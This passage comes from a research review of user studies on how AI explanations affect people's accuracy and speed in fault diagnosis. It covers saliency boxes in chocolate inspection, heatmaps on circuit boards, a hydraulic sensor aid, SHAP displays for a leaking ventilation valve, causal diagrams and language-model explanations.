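| Fault present, verdict "okay", no box | 10% | 23.3% / 25.9% | 43.1% / 50.9% |
| No fault, verdict "okay", no box | 23% | 1.9% / 1.1% | 2.8% / 2.2% |
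| No fault, box on a sound bar | 10% | 7.9% / 8.1% | 9.5% / 6.7% |
| All pictures | 100% | 14.3% / 8.7% | 24.3% / 12.5% |

Correctly placed boxes removed most of the errors, but misplaced boxes added many. The changes in the other three situations were too small to distinguish from chance. People also worked faster with boxes, taking 2.2 seconds per picture instead of 3.4 in the second experiment.

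Eye tracking in the second experiment showed that when the box was misplaced, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had only the verdict. They looked at the actual fault in 54 per cent of these pictures, down from 75 per cent. Individuals differed a great deal, and only a few almost completely stopped searching.

In these cases people relied too much on the highlight. When they saw sound chocolate inside the box, they often rejected the correct verdict of "faulty" and concluded that the whole mould was fine. A technician could make the same mistake with a correct alert about a damaged bearing if the saliency map pointed to the wrong end of the motor. The technician would open that end, find a healthy bearing and close the job.

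The project's plan, DFG's *Explainable artificial intelligence for fault diagnosis*, predicted that explanations would make people faster when the AI was right and more accurate when it was wrong. In these experiments, explanations did make people faster when the AI was right, but boxes had no clear effect on accuracy when it missed a fault or raised a false alarm. People made fewer errors mainly when the AI's verdict and the box were both right.

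### Why the two studies seem to disagree

In both studies, people made fewer errors overall with highlights. The chocolate study has a reputation for showing harm because it reported the cases with a misplaced box separately. The Siemens results do not separate out the boards whose heatmap marked the wrong place, so a similar harm could be hidden in the averages.

The share of bad highlights also differed. The Siemens AI was wrong on about 2.5 per cent of images, while in the chocolate experiments three boxes in ten were around sound chocolate. But in the second experiment, a well-placed box lowered the error rate by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one raised it by 24.8, so the harm would outweigh the benefit only if more than about 55 per cent of the boxes on faulty moulds were misplaced.

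That figure depends on people treating the boxes the same way however reliable they are, which they probably wouldn't. Müller and colleagues cite earlier research on visual cues, in which people relied more on cues that were usually right and so made more mistakes on the rare occasions when a cue was wrong. A better system would misplace fewer boxes, but each misplaced box could cause more mistakes.

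The tasks and starting points also differed. Participants in the second chocolate experiment had five seconds to find a small crack among 81 identical bars, and without a box they missed about a third of the faults that the AI had correctly reported. A box could save them a lot of searching, which is also why a misplaced one was harmful. Siemens workers knew the products, had a faultless board beside each image and averaged about five seconds per image with or without heatmaps. They may have had enough time to look beyond the highlighted area, although the study didn't track their eye movements.

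A factory could measure its own risk fairly easily by taking a sample of confirmed defects and recording whether the highlight was on each defect. It would need to measure this separately from the accuracy of the verdicts, because a verdict can be right while its highlight is wrong.

### Sixty-eight studies of saliency maps

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 52 publications containing 68 user studies of saliency maps. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but in many studies they had no effect or made it worse. The method used to produce the maps made surprisingly little difference.

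The review divides the studies by what people had to do. In *AI-focused* tasks, they judged the classifier, for instance by predicting its output or detecting a bias. In *image-focused* tasks, they judged the picture with the AI's help, as the Siemens workers did. The maps helped more often in AI-focused tasks, though usually only when the AI was wrong. In image-focused tasks, they usually helped only when it was right.

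This fits what a saliency map shows. A highlight on the background of a picture can help an engineer judge the classifier, but it can't help an inspector find the defect. The chocolate experiments follow the image-focused pattern, and so do the radiologists, who improved by accepting more correct verdicts. The Siemens workers are an exception because they also overruled more wrong verdicts.

Müller's review excluded studies that used simulated AI, as the chocolate experiments did. It also excluded time series and other plots of data, so its findings do not cover a heat map over a vibration signal, where a person may see nothing recognisable in the highlighted stretch. The review set no minimum standard for sample size or statistical testing, and some of the studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one.

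### A maintenance aid that disclosed its reasons

In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) tested explanations for sensor data, which maintenance decisions usually depend on. Their 24 participants were chemical engineering students at the University of Toronto, ten of whom had worked in process operations. A decision aid estimated whether a valve, pump or cooler in a hydraulic system was working normally, malfunctioning slightly or failing, and the participants then gave their own estimate. They had to judge how severe a fault was as well as detect it, but did not have to find its cause or choose a repair.

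Each participant used four versions of the display: one with no explanation, one with the weight of each sensor in the aid's estimate, one with IF-THEN rules, and one with both weights and rules. The aid was wrong in 8 of 48 cases. In four of these, it used a sensor that the imaginary company's procedure did not allow. In the other four, it gave too much weight to a calculated value close to a threshold, where measurement noise could change the result.

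The explanations had no statistically significant effect on the accuracy of the estimates, on how often people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice, or on trust, workload, confidence or response time.

The study had too few participants for this result to show that the explanations were useless. With sensor weights, the odds of a correct estimate were about 1.5 times as high as without an explanation, a difference just short of statistical significance. There is much less evidence on wrong advice, because participants made only 48 decisions about it with each version of the display. Those data are consistent with anything from 40 per cent lower odds of rejecting a wrong estimate to more than three times the odds.

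The experiment's design also gave participants little need for the explanations. Every version of the display included the sensor graphs and a table of probabilities, and the researchers had taught participants to calculate the component's condition from them step by step. Anyone who followed this procedure could check the aid without reading its explanations. The weights could still have saved time, because participants could spot four of the errors just by noticing a forbidden sensor in the list, but response times did not change.

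Rajabiyazdi and colleagues mention earlier experiments with conflicting results. In some, people performed better and adjusted their trust more accurately when the automation disclosed more information. In another, people performed worse with any explanation than with none, although they reported understanding the system better.

Azadi, Schobesberger and colleagues (2025), in *Do Users Exploit XAI-saliency Maps in AI-supported Decision Making?*, tracked the eyes of ten people who each made 20 predictive maintenance decisions about textile fibre production. Some were shown saliency maps. Compared with the rest, they made decisions slightly closer to those of experts and were not significantly slower. They also trusted the model more, were less suspicious of it, and spent less time looking at its input data. Azadi and colleagues suggest that the group with maps may have trusted the model too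 much. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but people shown a highlight in the chocolate experiments also looked less at everything else.

### Ventilation engineers and a leaking valve

Interviews and surveys can show which evidence specialists look for, but not whether people make better decisions. *XAI-Based Fault Detection, Diagnosis and Monitoring Method for Air Handling Units* (Meas, 2022) surveyed seven engineers about a classifier trained on data from a shopping mall's ventilation. They rated three ways of presenting SHAP scores for two faults. The ratings below, out of 5, show how strongly they agreed that the explanation represented the actual fault.

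| Fault | Scores for one moment | Stacked scores over time | Sensor readings over time, with scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty fan pressure sensor | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Leaking heating valve | 3.1 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

The engineers preferred the version that showed the readings themselves. But they saw that version last, and Meas had designed it around requirements they had given earlier, so the comparison was not neutral. The survey also presented both diagnoses as actual faults, so it did not test whether the engineers would notice a wrong one.

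The leaking valve shows why the readings mattered. The ventilation unit warms incoming air with heat recovered from the outgoing air, and should open the valve to its heating coil only when heat recovery is running at full speed. In the case Meas describes, heat recovery was running at 19 per cent and the valve was shut, but the air was about 6 °C warmer after the coil than before it. Hot water was evidently leaking through the valve.

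SHAP attributed 50.5 per cent of the diagnosis to the temperature difference, 27.8 per cent to the speed of the heat recovery and none to the position of the valve. An engineer needs to know that position, because warm air after an open valve is normal heating. A display that listed only the sensors with the highest scores would have left out the reading that confirms the leak. Meas therefore let engineers add sensors of their choice, which four of the seven had asked for.

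Their other requests were more about deciding what to do about the fault than about the classifier. Two wanted to know the cost of leaving the fault alone. One wanted to know how often it had occurred before, since a recurring fault may be the effect of another problem, and one wanted a fault-free sample for comparison. One engineer also said that a short history of readings makes a sudden fault easier to recognise, while the current readings may be enough for a gradual one.

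Expert reviews of this kind are common and usually favourable. In *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing* (Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues, 2026), for example, experts judged explanations of faults in crimped joints to be relevant and easy to interpret. Like the ventilation survey, that assessment measured opinions of the explanations, not decisions made with them.

### Finding the cause

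*Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) studied a task closer to fault diagnosis. Its 45 participants helped an automated system recover from a failed action. One group received no explanation, one was told which action had failed, and one was also told the cause. Participants given either explanation were better at understanding the failure and working out a solution than those given none, and felt more confident. But only those told the cause found the task significantly easier.

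An alert that identifies a failed component but not the cause resembles the explanation that named only the action. For example, if a blocked strainer stops a pump, the alert "pump 3 has stopped" leaves the operator to find the blockage. The experiment lasted under half an hour and its participants were not technicians, so its results are only an indication of what people in a plant would do.

Cause-and-effect diagrams could provide that missing step. Earlier research had found them helpful, but had mostly used very small ones. In *Complex causal diagrams of faults*, Schmidt, Klausing and colleagues gave people a diagram of chocolate production with 88 variables and asked them to identify possible causes of faults. Participants read most of the causal relations correctly but often missed long chains and indirect paths. About a third could not work out the more general principles behind the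 faults.

Operators most need help when a fault is several causal steps away from the alarm, because those faults are the hardest to guess. A display could help by marking the path from the suspected fault to the alarm.

Schmidt and colleagues also asked participants to identify problems afterwards without the diagram. Participants tended to have learned either very detailed or very general facts, which often did not help them choose an action. For example, someone might remember that a particular temperature affects a particular property of the chocolate, or that cooling matters, but not which part of the cooling system to check. A maintenance diagram organised around parts that a technician can test would probably be more useful.

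### Explanations written by language models

Many systems use language models to write explanations, but there is little evidence from operators about these explanations. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines how they go wrong. It assumes that a well-written but false explanation misleads operators, and states that it did not test this assumption. Studies of automation bias make the assumption plausible, since they found that operators accept incorrect recommendations without looking for contrary evidence, but those studies did not involve explanations from language models.

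Developers sometimes ask experts to read the output. For *QoEReasoner* (2026), a system that diagnoses faults in mobile phone networks, three specialists jointly reviewed 50 reports written with GPT-5.2. The system takes about three minutes to produce a diagnosis, while an expert working by hand often needs 30 to 60. The three minutes don't include any time an engineer spends checking the report. A careful check that took half an hour would use up most of the time saved, but if engineers skipped it, the saving would depend on the reports being right.

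The best available indication comes from outside industry. In the wildlife experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who read a language model's explanation accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than people who saw passages from the source. A similar test in a plant could give operators the same diagnoses, some of them wrong, with either a written explanation or the relevant sensor trends. It would need to count the wrong diagnoses that operators accept separately from the faults they miss.

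### Experience and expertise

Results so far are mixed on whether experienced people catch bad explanations. Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit board task with people recruited online who had no experience of it. Heatmaps improved their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, not much less than the 7.7 for factory workers. Finding a visible defect at a marked spot apparently takes little specialist knowledge.

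Experts may also gain less from an explanation. Müller and colleagues cite research on mammograms in which visual cues helped the less able readers but made the most able ones worse. Highlights keep people who search poorly from missing things, but may distract those who search well.

Bearing diagnosis requires more interpretation than either task, because people without training can tell little from a vibration plot. Zhao, Castelle and Turkay (2025) studied it and found that practitioners with much experience but less expertise were the most easily misled. If that holds more widely, a plant should not rely on years of service to decide who can safely review the system's diagnoses. It could instead test reviewers on past cases, including some with wrong explanations, to see who notices the errors.

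### Comparing people with the AI alone

The inspection studies allow one further comparison, with the accuracy the AI would have reached if nobody had checked its verdicts.

| Task | AI alone | People with the AI's verdict or score | People who also saw a highlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards (balanced accuracy) | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Chest X-rays (balanced accuracy) | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
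| Chocolate, first experiment | 80% | 85.7% | 91.3% |
| Chocolate, second experiment | 80% | 75.7% | 87.5% |

In three of the four cases, people who saw only the verdict or score did worse than the AI. People who also saw highlights did better than the AI in all four, though only slightly with circuit boards and X-rays. The table has no figures for people working without AI, so it does not show whether people using the AI did better than people working alone. The first chocolate experiment included rounds without AI, but the paper does not report their results.

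These results are better than usual. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, which include diagnosis. Combinations did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference overall.

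An average close to zero can include explanations that help a great deal and others that do nothing or cause harm. In the inspection studies, highlights showed people where to look, and they could often see at a glance whether a component was missing or a bar was cracked. Fok and Weld expected easily checked explanations like these to work. The hydraulic experiment found no clear benefit from showing sensor weights, which described how the aid had reached its estimate. Participants already had the readings they needed to check that estimate. The studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so the comparison supports Fok and Weld's argument but does not prove it.

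None of these experiments shows a similar gain for faults that a technician has to infer from sensor readings. A technician can see that a highlighted bar is cracked, but looking more closely at a highlighted rise in vibration won't show whether it comes from the impeller, the shaft or the mounting.
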